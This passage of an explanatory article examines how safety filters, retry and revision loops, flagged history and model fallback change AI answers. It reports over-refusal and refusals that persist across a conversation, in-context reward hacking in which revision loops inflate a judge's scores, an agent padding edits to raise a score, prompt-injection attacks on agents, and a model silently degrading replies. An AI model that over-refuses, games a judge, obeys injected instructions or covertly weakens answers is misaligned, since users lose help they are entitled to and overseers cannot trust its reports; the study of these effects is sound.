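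The correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings was 0.49 for the ordinary model's text, 0.35 with the output filter and 0.17 with both filters. The correlation fell because the filter removes text that both classifiers recognise as toxic, so the remaining high scores come mostly from text on which the classifiers disagree.

Identity terms make this worse. In the ordinary model's output, 4.1% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all continuations. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained it. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged about a third to be false positives, a third toxic and a third unclear.

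A developer who watches only the toxicity score could therefore keep tightening the filter and see the score improve, even though most of the additional text it rejects is harmless. Welbl and colleagues think it is unclear whether lowering the score further would make the text less toxic to a human reader. Human ratings are imperfect too, since the judges in this study agreed only moderately and were unsure how to rate sarcasm, neutral reports of crime, or quotations of something offensive.

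### Losses that an average can hide

The researchers also warn that detoxified models get worse at text by and about marginalised groups. Most of their evidence comes from models trained on filtered data. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of whether a model can use information from earlier in a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its performance dropped more on text about actresses than on text about actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for the comparison dialect. These losses come from training on less text, so they aren't evidence about a filter that doesn't change the model.

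The researchers calculated how much output filters increase the loss, or the logarithm of perplexity, on a set of Wikipedia sentences. A higher loss means the filter makes the sentences less probable. Returning the best of four drafts raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13, with little difference between ethnic groups or between actors and actresses.

That looks reassuring, but the paper proves that loss can barely register this kind of harm. If the filter accepts every text with at least some tiny probability ε, then for a text of n tokens

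increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

The filter makes a rejected text up to 1/ε times less likely, but the loss averages that penalty over the text's tokens. If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.18, which increases perplexity by about 20%. A filter could reject every text about women, so that its users would practically never read one, and still stay within that limit.

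The calculation can also be run in reverse, to estimate the share of sentences rejected from the rise in loss. With a very strict threshold of 0.01 and the same ε, the loss rose by 0.21 on sentences about European Americans and by 0.30 on sentences about Hispanic Americans. If the sentences average 25 tokens, the filter rejected roughly 29% of the first group and 41% of the second, although they come from Wikipedia and presumably contain few insults. At a threshold of 0.05, the estimate is about 4% for both groups. The 0.01 threshold would therefore make text about Hispanic Americans about a sixth rarer relative to text about European Americans, while the 0.05 threshold would not change the balance.

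### Changing the subject

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a clearer drawback to filtering whole answers. They sampled ten continuations from GPT-2 and kept the one with the lowest toxicity score. They compared this filter with PPLM, GeDi (which combines the model's next-word probabilities with those of a second model), and a version of GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic text.

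Xu and colleagues measured perplexity by having each model score existing tweets rather than generate text. A filter acts only after the model has written something, so it can't change those scores, and they gave the filtered model the same perplexity as plain GPT-2. This follows from how they define perplexity and isn't evidence that the filter is harmless. Welbl and colleagues got a difference above zero because they treated the model and its filter as a single system.

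Human judges did rate the filter's text as less fluent than plain GPT-2's. The researchers took the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-aligned English, and had each system write 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers then compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2 and chose the better one for topic, fluency and style. They also rated PPLM and GeDi as less fluent than plain GPT-2, but not the model with extra training.

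Every method was more likely to change the subject on prompts in African-American English. In one example, the writer of a tweet confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman. The filtered continuation stayed on the topic of the encounter when the tweet was in White-aligned English, but changed the subject to heaven when it was in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' bias against African-American English. Perspective API, for example, scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets in Welbl and colleagues' data above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the tweets in White-aligned English. If a classifier treats the dialect itself as toxic, the lowest-scoring of ten drafts will tend to be one that avoids both the dialect and the subject. Changing the subject is also a form of evasion, so this is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring evasiveness.

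Two differences may explain why judges noticed a loss of fluency with Xu and colleagues' filter but not with Welbl and colleagues'. Welbl and colleagues' filter stopped at the first draft that passed and never drew more than four. Xu and colleagues' filter always drew ten and took the most extreme one, even when the first draft was fine, so a rare defect could become up to ten times as common. Their judges also chose between two texts side by side, which reveals smaller differences than answering "yes", "somewhat" or "no" about one text.

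The second result comes from only 50 tweets per dialect, and the researchers accept that some of the damage may come from the mismatch between tweets and the web comments used to build their detoxification methods. They also note that GPT-2 rarely wrote a non-toxic continuation after a toxic opening, so the filter had few to choose from.

### How strict can a filter be before readers notice?

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research measured this directly for a filter on story sentences. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. If the classifier judged that someone got hurt in the new sentence, the model wrote another, up to 100 drafts in total.

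To choose the threshold, the researchers collected human preferences once and reused them. Contractors compared between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered drafts for each prompt and picked the better one in each pair. For any threshold, the researchers could keep only the drafts that would pass and count how often contractors had preferred them. A preference rate of 50% means that filtering makes no difference to quality. The researchers chose the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%.

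That threshold was about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a draft passed only if the classifier scored it as almost certainly free of injury. At this threshold, the classifiers rejected about 30% of randomly chosen drafts and 50% to 60% of the drafts that the loop drew, so the loop drew an average of 2 to 2.5 drafts per prompt. The rejection rate was higher in the loop because difficult prompts needed more drafts.

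Only 2.4% of the unfiltered drafts described an injury, but the classifiers also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. Roughly nine in ten rejected drafts were therefore harmless, which is an example of the false positive paradox. This makes the experiment a good test of what happens when a loop rejects mostly acceptable text.

Filtering had very little effect. On 5,000 new prompts, the four versions of the classifier scored between 49.2% and 49.6%, each with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. These scores count a prompt as a loss if none of its 100 drafts passed, which happened for 3 to 13 prompts.

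This average doesn't seem to hide a large effect on the minority of drafts that the filter replaced. The researchers counted a comparison as a tie whenever the unfiltered draft would have passed anyway, so the whole difference comes from the other 30% or so of cases. For the overall score to reach 49.2% to 49.6%, readers must have preferred the replacements in about 47% to 49% of those cases.

The researchers also found no significant loss of quality in early trials at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.5. A yes-or-no filter that accepts the same share of drafts on every prompt would reach that divergence by passing about 61% of them.

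The task was easy because a story can nearly always continue without an injury, which left the filter plenty of good alternatives. Filtering is harder when someone asks how much of a painkiller is too much, because the detail most likely to trigger the classifier is the answer itself. The Redwood researchers say they don't expect every important task to be this easy. They also note that their system wrote only one sentence at a time, and that the loss could be larger over a whole story. For example, one sentence in which every blow misses might work in a battle scene, but a whole chapter of them would read oddly.

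### Steering costs more as it gets stronger

Methods that act on every word do worse in the same kinds of test. More than 80% of the crowdworkers in Xu and colleagues' experiment found GeDi's continuations less on topic than plain GPT-2's. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

Perplexity depends heavily on the strength of the steering. GeDi's default strength of 30 gave nearly infinite perplexities, so the researchers lowered it to 0.3. Without steering, the model's perplexity on African-American English was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting they plotted, it was almost 400 times as high.

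Newer models than GPT-2 show the same pattern. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers a model's attention heads, the components that let it draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. It identifies the heads that seem most responsible for toxic text by comparing toxic sentences with harmless paraphrases, then adds a fixed adjustment to those heads at every step to push their activations towards the harmless pattern. The method doesn't use a classifier to choose when to steer, so it steers harmless answers as well.

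The table shows results on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with harmless rewrites. GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a three-point scale, where higher is better.

| Model | Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
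| Llama-3-8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | None | | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 5 | 0.248 | 10.5 | 1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

Moderate steering removed about a fifth to a quarter of the toxicity and reduced fluency only slightly. Strong steering removed nearly all the toxicity but also most of the fluency. The two systems with the lowest toxicity scores produced text that barely makes sense, and they probably scored low because such text contains little for a toxicity classifier to flag. Ranking the systems by toxicity alone would therefore be misleading.

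The right strength also has to be found separately for each model. Raising the strength from 2 to 5 on 18 heads made Mistral-7B's text much less fluent. A fourth model, Qwen-7B, stayed fluent at a strength of 10 on 72 heads but was hardly less toxic than before.

Wang and colleagues say their method preserves fluency, which is fair for the settings they recommend. Two people rated 60 texts without knowing which system had written them. They gave the steered Llama model 1.79 out of 2 for fluency, compared with 1.89 for the ordinary one, and judged it about a quarter less toxic. On another set of prompts, GPT-4o-mini's fluency ratings fell by 0.16 to 0.22 for three of the four models and rose by 0.24 for Llama. The ratings differed by about as much between the two halves of the data, so these changes are weak evidence of either a loss or a gain.

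Other ways of intervening mid-answer also made the output worse. SafeNudge made a model worse at following instructions, and blocking words one at a time produced less coherent sentences than a method that could also delete words.

### Variety is harder to judge

A loop that returns whole drafts can only rarely give two people identical text. By the same reasoning as for defects, the chance that two returned answers match is at most N² times the chance that two first drafts match, where N is the average number of drafts the loop draws. If two first drafts of a paragraph match once in a million times and N is 2.5, two returned answers match at most about six times in a million.

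Stock replies are the exception. In the painkiller example with a limit of three drafts, 26% of requests end in the same prepared sentence, so two people who ask the question both receive it about 7% of the time. That is far more repetition than retrying alone could cause. A developer who wants varied answers should probably worry more about what the system shows when retries run out than about the number of retries.

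Backtracking could reduce variety in a different way, because Botta and colleagues' system replaces erased tokens with the model's most likely choices. They report that this didn't make the bracket strings less diverse, but the system replaced at most 16 tokens in any output, so any effect would probably be small. The score in their Python test combines correctness with variety, so the gain could come entirely from fewer mistakes. The baseline figure is also uncertain enough that the whole gain could be chance. Neither test measures whether essays on the same question all make the same argument.

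The experiments on prose didn't measure variety, although some could have. Welbl and colleagues had 25 continuations of every prompt, enough to measure it, but used them only to look for toxicity. GPT-2 and the story generator also only continue a text, so they rarely produce evasive outputs such as refusals or stock phrases. A chat model produces both, and both easily pass a safety classifier. Filtering could therefore make a chat model evasive much more often than a story generator, so Redwood's result is weak evidence that a chatbot would stay direct.

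Redwood's method of reusing ratings would work well here. People could label each draft in a set as direct, vague or a refusal, and note its main point. A developer could then simulate different thresholds on those drafts and see how the mix of labels and main points changes, without new labelling. The prompts should come from subjects that the classifier often flags, such as medicine or chemistry.

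## What happens when the verdict stays in the conversation?

A retry loop discards the flagged draft, so the next attempt starts from the same prompt with the same odds of being flagged. Other systems leave information in the conversation that the model reads before it writes again. Some deliberately tell the model what was wrong with its answer and ask for a better one. Others just leave the flagged text in the chat history, where the classifier may judge it again on every later turn.

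### Asking the model to revise its answer

In a critique-and-rewrite loop, the model writes a draft and a critic judges it. The critic can be a safety classifier, which returns a score and perhaps a policy category, or a language model that explains its objection. If the draft fails, the software adds the draft and the critic's output to the prompt, asks for a revision, and checks that too. It stops when a version passes or it reaches the limit on rounds.

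Suppose someone took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets at noon, still has a headache, and asks when they can take more and how much is too much in a day. The answers, scores and objections below are invented, and the example uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Version | Answer | Score | Critic's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You can take two more from 4 pm. Don't take more than eight in 24 hours, and count any cold remedies that contain paracetamol. Going over can damage your liver before you feel ill, so get help straight away even if you feel fine. | 0.81 | States how much is dangerous |
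| 2 | You can take more in a few hours. Stay within the limit on the packet. Going over can damage your liver before you feel ill, so get help straight away even if you feel fine. | 0.58 | Describes the effects of an overdose |
| 3 | Follow the instructions on the packet, and speak to a pharmacist if the pain continues. | 0.07 | None |

Each revision does what the critic asked. Version 3 reads well but answers neither question. It also drops the warning about liver damage, which is probably the sentence most likely to protect this person.

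Unlike resampling a few times, revision can make a rare kind of draft common, because the critic's objections change the probabilities of what the model writes next. A model that rarely gave the vague answer might then give it nearly every time. But revision can also help when almost every draft contains a harmless phrase that the classifier flags. One comment from the critic may be enough for the model to drop the phrase, whereas resampling would keep failing.

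### When the score rises and the writing doesn't improve

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. It usually comes up in training, but a revision loop can produce it within a single conversation, without changing the model's weights. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The researchers ran five rounds of this with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, in four settings that varied how many earlier rounds each copy had in its context. Three human annotators then scored every version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

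With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores for the original essays roughly matched the human scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other parts of the rubric, the human scores stalled after one revision or dropped in the last few.

One of the GPT-3.5 essays scored higher after only minor changes. The judge's feedback was that the essay needed deeper reflection, so the author changed some wording and added two stock sentences about trust and collaboration at the end. The score for depth rose from 7 to 9. When the author then returned the essay unchanged, its score for detail fell from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in these scores is noise.

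When another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the history, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the gap wasn't simply due to GPT-3.5 being a bad judge. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way. That is plausible, although 23 essays per setting is too few to show that the gap disappeared completely. A safety classifier that sees only the latest draft and is a different model from the author might be less prone to this problem, but the study never paired an author with a judge from a different model.

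Another 2024 study, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, looked for damage to something the score doesn't measure. They report that when a model revised tweets to make them more engaging, the tweets also became more toxic, as measured with simulated humans. A safety loop would instead score harm and leave usefulness unmeasured.

Neither study optimised a safety classifier's score, and the essay study used models from 2023. GPT-4's scores were less inflated than GPT-3.5's, and the human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds, which is some reason to expect less inflation from current models. But the failure still happens. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent system in which an edit with no real content raised the judge's score, and compares this to the earlier findings. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

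A theoretical paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), helps explain why results from one kind of loop don't carry over to another. It compares score-gaming through training, selection among outputs, and revised prompts. Wahi argues that the methods can't be ranked by risk based only on how far each moves from the original model, because the risk also depends on where the scorer makes mistakes. In the paracetamol example, the classifier gives its best score to an answer with almost nothing in it, and the critic's objections push revisions directly toward that answer.

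Repeated revision can also make text worse when nobody is scoring it. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model kept revising its own answer with no check on whether each version was better. The answers became wordier, and the ninth beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Adding a judge prevented most of this, because it could stop the process when a revision no longer helped. A safety loop could similarly compare versions for usefulness as well as safety, but only if more than one version passes, and in the paracetamol example only the useless one does.

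### Feedback that keeps the useful part

Feedback can also make a system both safer and more useful. The clearest evidence comes from agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents against prompt injection, where an attacker slips an instruction into the task or into something the agent reads. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden command to email the user's files to a stranger. In their system, TRIAD, a guardrail model reads the agent's plan before each action. It can approve the plan, tell the agent to refuse, or give written feedback and ask for a new plan, up to a set number of times.

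They ran this loop with two guardrails. TS-Guard, from an earlier system, rates each step and converts the rating into a safe or unsafe verdict. Tri-Guard, which they trained, also explains how the plan relates to the user's intent and can mark the plan for revision. The table shows results averaged over four agents and two kinds of injection.

| Guardrail in the loop | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Tasks refused |
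|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| TS-Guard | 8% | 16% | 63% |
| Tri-Guard | 10% | 69% | 20% |

Both guardrails stopped most attacks, but with TS-Guard the agents completed fewer tasks than they did with no guardrail. Agents told only that their plan is unsafe seem to abandon the whole task. The comparison somewhat favors Tri-Guard because its training data included tasks with injected instructions, labelled as cases for revision. Still, *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduced TS-Guard, also found that agents were safer and more useful when they received the guardrail's full output.

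When attackers hid instructions in tool results, Tri-Guard cut successful attacks on GPT-5.1, the strongest agent, from 27% to 11%. Completed tasks rose from 70% to 73%.

However, an injected command is unrelated to the user's request, so an agent can drop it and still finish the task. In the paracetamol question, the flagged detail is the answer, so dropping it would leave the question unanswered. These experiments also measured task completion rather than prose quality, so they can't show whether revised text becomes vaguer or less fluent.

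*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes a guardrail for questions about images and text that limits revision. It has four verdicts, and "warn" on a finished answer triggers exactly one revision. If the guardrail returns "warn" before the model has written anything, the model receives instructions to give a helpful answer with relevant precautions and not to invent risks. A "review" verdict prompts the user for more context. With a limit of one revision, the paracetamol loop would have stopped at version 2, which at least keeps the liver warning.

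### Why one flag can lead to more

Flagged text can also affect later answers when nobody asks for a revision. Continuing after a flag without a reset "will result in continued refusals", according to the May 2026 text of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*. In a later version, Anthropic adds that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal.

Anthropic doesn't explain why, but it's probably because a classifier that reads the whole history will find the text it flagged last time, and so may flag even a harmless follow-up such as "can you make that shorter?" *Guardrails*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes a way to prevent this. When an Amazon guardrail flags a user's message, the toolkit overwrites that message in the history so that it doesn't cause the guardrail to block follow-up questions too.

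Anecdotal complaints from users match the documentation. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had simple follow-ups rejected because of something earlier in the conversation, and had to start new sessions.

When flags persist, a small error rate can block many more answers in long conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of turns in a 40-turn conversation. If each flag affects only its own turn, users lose 0.5% of their answers. If the first flag also blocks every later turn, they lose 9.6% on average, about 19 times as many. This loss falls entirely on the 18% of conversations that get a flag, and those flagged early lose nearly every answer. A false positive rate measured on single messages does not account for these additional lost answers.

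Harmless context can also make a classifier less likely to flag. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the text that guardrails were judging. Harmless Wikipedia articles made the guardrails more likely to judge users' questions safe, which reduced false positives but also caused them to miss some unsafe questions. A long harmless conversation could plausibly have a similar effect, though the paper tested reference documents rather than earlier turns of a chat.

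### Do models keep refusing too?

The model reads its earlier refusal along with the rest of the conversation, so it might refuse again even if no classifier intervenes. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites two earlier results that point this way. In one study of multi-turn attacks, the success rate was 54.7% overall and 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. The difference could partly reflect the requests, since models are more likely to refuse the most obviously harmful ones from the start. The other study inserted examples of refusals into the prompt and found that attacks succeeded less often, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

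An earlier refusal may not explain every later one. In Jordan's control tests on nine production models, answering a harmless question first lowered every model's compliance with the next request, by 4 to 35 percentage points, even though the models had refused nothing.

The *CarryOnBench* benchmark follows conversations for longer. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) took 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, and simulated users' follow-up messages to 14 models. For each request, they made a checklist of harmless information that would help the user, averaging about 18 items. They counted how many of these items the model had provided by the end of the conversation.

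| Condition | Checklist items provided, average of 14 models |
|---|---|
| First answer, purpose not stated | 24% |
| Single answer, purpose stated at the start | 53% |
| Whole conversation, user never explains the purpose | 35% |
| Whole conversation, user explains the purpose | 60% |

The models keep their first interpretation of a request, but an explanation usually changes it. Conversations that began with a complete refusal improved the most after an explanation and stayed poor without one. Each extra message that revealed the user's purpose added about 10 percentage points.

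How much of the checklist a reply covers depends heavily on what the user says. Replies to messages that explained the purpose covered 16.4 points more than the model's average, while replies to complaints about the refusal covered 7.1 points less. Replies to short messages such as "I see, okay" covered 16.1 points less. Zheng and colleagues take this to mean that models become more cautious when users disengage, but a reply to "I see, okay" would be unlikely to contain new information anyway.

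Recovery came with more harmful output. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of conversations with at least one answer rated harmful rose from 7.9% at the first turn to 12.2% after explanations, and for Qwen3-Next-80B it rose from 9.4% to 65.0%. Part of this increase comes from the scoring, which takes the worst answer in each conversation, because longer conversations have more answers. The checklist score, in contrast, favors longer conversations because it adds up what the model provided over several turns. Conversation length less easily explains the large difference between the two models.

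### What a reset removes

All of the refusals in *CarryOnBench* came from the models themselves. An explanation from the user can change a model's response, but it may not change a classifier's if the flagged sentence is still in the conversation. The user should therefore stay in the conversation and explain if the model refused, but if a classifier refused, the developer should change the text it reads. Users who see only a polite apology often can't tell which kind of refusal they got. Developers using Anthropic's service can, because a classifier's refusal carries a special stop code while a model's refusal arrives as ordinary text.

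The smallest repair is to delete or rephrase the flagged turn. Deleting it removes the trigger along with everything else in the turn. If the paracetamol user mentioned a liver condition in the same message, the model will answer the next question without that information. Rephrasing keeps such facts and works well if a particular wording triggered the classifier, but it helps much less if the subject did.

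Software that edits the history automatically can leave in the text that triggered the filter. By default, Strands Agents overwrites only the user's message, not the model's output. Its documentation includes an example of a guardrail flagging a model's refusal to give instructions for explosives, so a refusal left in the history could set off the filter again. In Pydantic's toolkit, the original message also stays in the history if one check cleans it before another blocks it.

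A developer can instead keep the whole conversation but have the classifier check only part of it. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains how to have the guardrail assess only the most recent message. Messages flagged earlier then can't be flagged again, and the model still has all the context. But the guardrail can miss harm spread over several messages, and it has to assess a message like "now double the amount" without the earlier messages that show what is being doubled.

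Clearing the history is the simplest option, and the sample code in Anthropic's documentation does this by emptying the list of messages after any refusal. This loses little after one question, but after an hour of work on a program it deletes the requirements, the decisions and the failed attempts, and the model may well repeat mistakes the user has already corrected. It also deletes every explanation the user has given, and in *CarryOnBench* such explanations were what improved the answers.

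Much of that last loss is recoverable. When the original request included its purpose, a single answer provided 53% of the checklist, compared with 60% over a whole conversation with explanations. An application that clears the history could therefore ask the user to restate the question and give their reason for asking, instead of leaving them with an empty chat.

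## What happened when flagged requests were handed to a weaker model?

A developer can send a flagged request to a different model instead of editing the history or starting again. In May 2026, Anthropic suggested that developers who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try the smaller Haiku 4.5, which had different restrictions. On 9 June 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had released to the public, and made the switch automatic. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

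Fable's classifiers mostly guard against help that only a very capable model can give, so a question that is off limits for Fable may be acceptable for Opus. Anthropic also argued at launch that an answer from Opus is much better for the user than a refusal.

A fallback changes the mix of answers differently from a retry. If the first model writes an answer y with probability p₁(y), the classifier passes it with probability a(y), and Z is the chance that a draft passes, then the user receives y with probability

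p₁(y)a(y) + (1 − Z)p₂(y)

where p₂ describes the second model. In the painkiller example, 63.5% of first drafts were flagged, and retrying cut the share of specific answers from 70% to 19%. If a second model writes the same mix and its own filter passes everything, the share is 7% + 63.5% × 70%, or about 51%. Handing the request over therefore causes much less drift towards vague answers, provided the operator is willing to let the second model be specific. The price is that a less capable model writes most of the answers.

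### How the handover works

In Anthropic's apps, the switch happens automatically unless the user turns it off. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to request it. As of the June 2026 version of Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, they can name up to three fallback models in each request, and the service tries them in order. It moves to the next model only after a classifier's flag, not after a crash or because a server is overloaded. If all the models decline, the developer gets the last refusal. If a fallback model is too busy, the developer gets the previous model's refusal.

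A classifier can flag a request before Fable writes anything or partway through the answer. If it flags the request partway through an answer that the developer would receive all at once, the service discards the partial text and the fallback model starts afresh. If the answer is being streamed, the user may have already read the first part, so the service keeps that text and the fallback model continues from it. According to AWS, developers on Amazon's cloud who write the retry themselves can choose either method, but they have to claim the discount on the retry within five minutes of the refusal.

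For about an hour after a fallback, the service sends further requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, because Fable's classifiers would probably flag the history again. In June this applied only to answers delivered all at once, but in the November version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* it also covers streamed answers. The apps similarly keep the conversation on the weaker model until the user switches back.

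A single false positive can therefore leave the user with the weaker model for many turns. In the earlier 40-turn example, each flag blocked every later answer. With a handoff, users would get those answers from the weaker model.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so a request can be flagged even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

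The filters that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI document for developers block an answer, cut it short or only score it, and leave any handover to the customer. A developer could add a second model to any of these, but would have to write the routing. (These are tools for people who build products, so they don't show what each company's own chatbot does after a flag.)

### The join between two models

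When a second model takes over a streamed answer partway through, the service gives it only the text that Fable had written for the user. The second model does not receive Fable's private reasoning, which may contain the plan for the rest of the answer.

Suppose Fable writes that there are three ways to purify a protein, describes the first, and gets flagged halfway through the second. Opus has to finish the second and supply a third, with no record of which method Fable would have described. It could repeat a point, change the notation or contradict an unstated assumption in Fable's text. A capable model will often manage this smoothly, since language models are trained to continue text, but the risk should grow with the length and complexity of the answer.

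The join could also affect safety. In a streamed handover, Opus receives an opening that a classifier has just flagged. This resembles a prefilling attack but is weaker, because Fable chooses the words of the opening, not the user. For retries that developers write themselves, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* specifies that the refused model's partial text should be sent back unchanged. Opus also has its own filters. Still, starting afresh avoids both this problem and the stylistic one.

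There is little published evidence on how such answers read. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, included a section on the impact of fallback, but as part of an audit that scored misconduct such as deceiving users and helping with misuse. The closest thing to a test of the switch between models is Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results, in which Opus sometimes took over from Fable partway through a task.

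*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives the pass rates:

| System | Tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Those it did alone | 22.8% |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 taking over | Those with a handover | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, with or without Opus 4.8 | All | 22.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Apparently those that Fable did alone | 15.8% |

The drop from 22.8% to 17.6% is about what you'd expect from switching to a weaker model. Opus scored 15.8% working alone, so the handover doesn't seem to have made the results worse than if Opus had done the tasks from the start. That comparison is rough because the two figures cover different tasks. GPT-5.5, a rival model, scored nearly the same on the tasks Fable did alone (23.8%) as on the whole set (24.0%), which suggests the other tasks weren't much harder.

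The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, but the three Fable pass rates are consistent with each other only if about 15% of tasks involved a handover. Some refused tasks may have been left out of the comparison. The pass rates also don't measure the quality of the prose, since a program can pass its tests even if the explanation that comes with it is disjointed.

A direct test would be easy to run. Evaluators could take streamed answers that switched models partway through, have Opus answer the same questions from the beginning, and ask readers to compare the two without knowing which was which. Any preference for the answers Opus wrote in full would be due to the switch itself.

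### How often it happened, and what it cost

Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, tested Fable before its release with Opus as the fallback. The rate varied widely with the subject:

| What the evaluators counted | Share with a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| Office and professional tasks (GDPval-AA) | 2% |
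| All tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

Anthropic's figure isn't directly comparable because it counts sessions. A session with 30 requests counts once whether Opus answered one of them or 29. But most of the variation must come from the subject, because science questions caused most of the fallbacks on the Intelligence Index. The 5% average is therefore a poor estimate of how often a biologist or a novelist would see a fallback.

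Vals AI, another evaluation company, scored Fable twice, once with Opus answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal marked as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank dropped from second to 94th.

That second drop mostly measures how many questions the classifiers flagged, rather than any damage they did. The two scores differ only by the flagged questions that Opus answered correctly. Those questions made up 37.6% of the test, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share.

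A user with fallback switched on loses only the flagged questions that Fable would have got right and Opus got wrong. The score with fallback was 93.18%, so no version of Fable could have scored more than 6.82 points higher. But a developer who didn't set up a fallback got no answer to more than a third of the questions.

Both of these are losses of capability. GPQA is a multiple-choice test that scores only the answer, so a refusal gets no marks and the fluency of Opus's explanations doesn't affect the score. The fall to 55.56% is therefore not evidence that fallback makes text less fluent. It isn't evidence of evasiveness either, because this system returns an explicit code, and usually a category, with each refusal.

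The scheme made Fable hard to evaluate, because a score that includes fallbacks mixes two models and a score without them describes a product few people would choose to use. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now records which model produced each response.

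### Two days of hidden limits

Anthropic at first handled requests about building frontier language models differently. Fable 5 answered them itself instead of refusing or handing them to a weaker model. According to its 319-page system card, safeguards would make these answers less effective, and the user would not be told.

The software engineer Simon Willison drew attention to the passage the day after launch. According to the passage as quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the methods could include rewriting the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or applying a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations accounted for all the affected requests and each sent a typical amount of traffic, about three in ten of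 their requests would have been degraded.

Anthropic gave two reasons. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it worried about how much recent models could speed up their own development. A spokesperson later added a third reason, which was to keep the American lead in chips and the software that runs on them.

Many AI researchers objected. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the visible filters were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and that the hidden ones were the damaging part. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies to protect its maker's goals. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a lab worried about self-improving AI should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have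 it.

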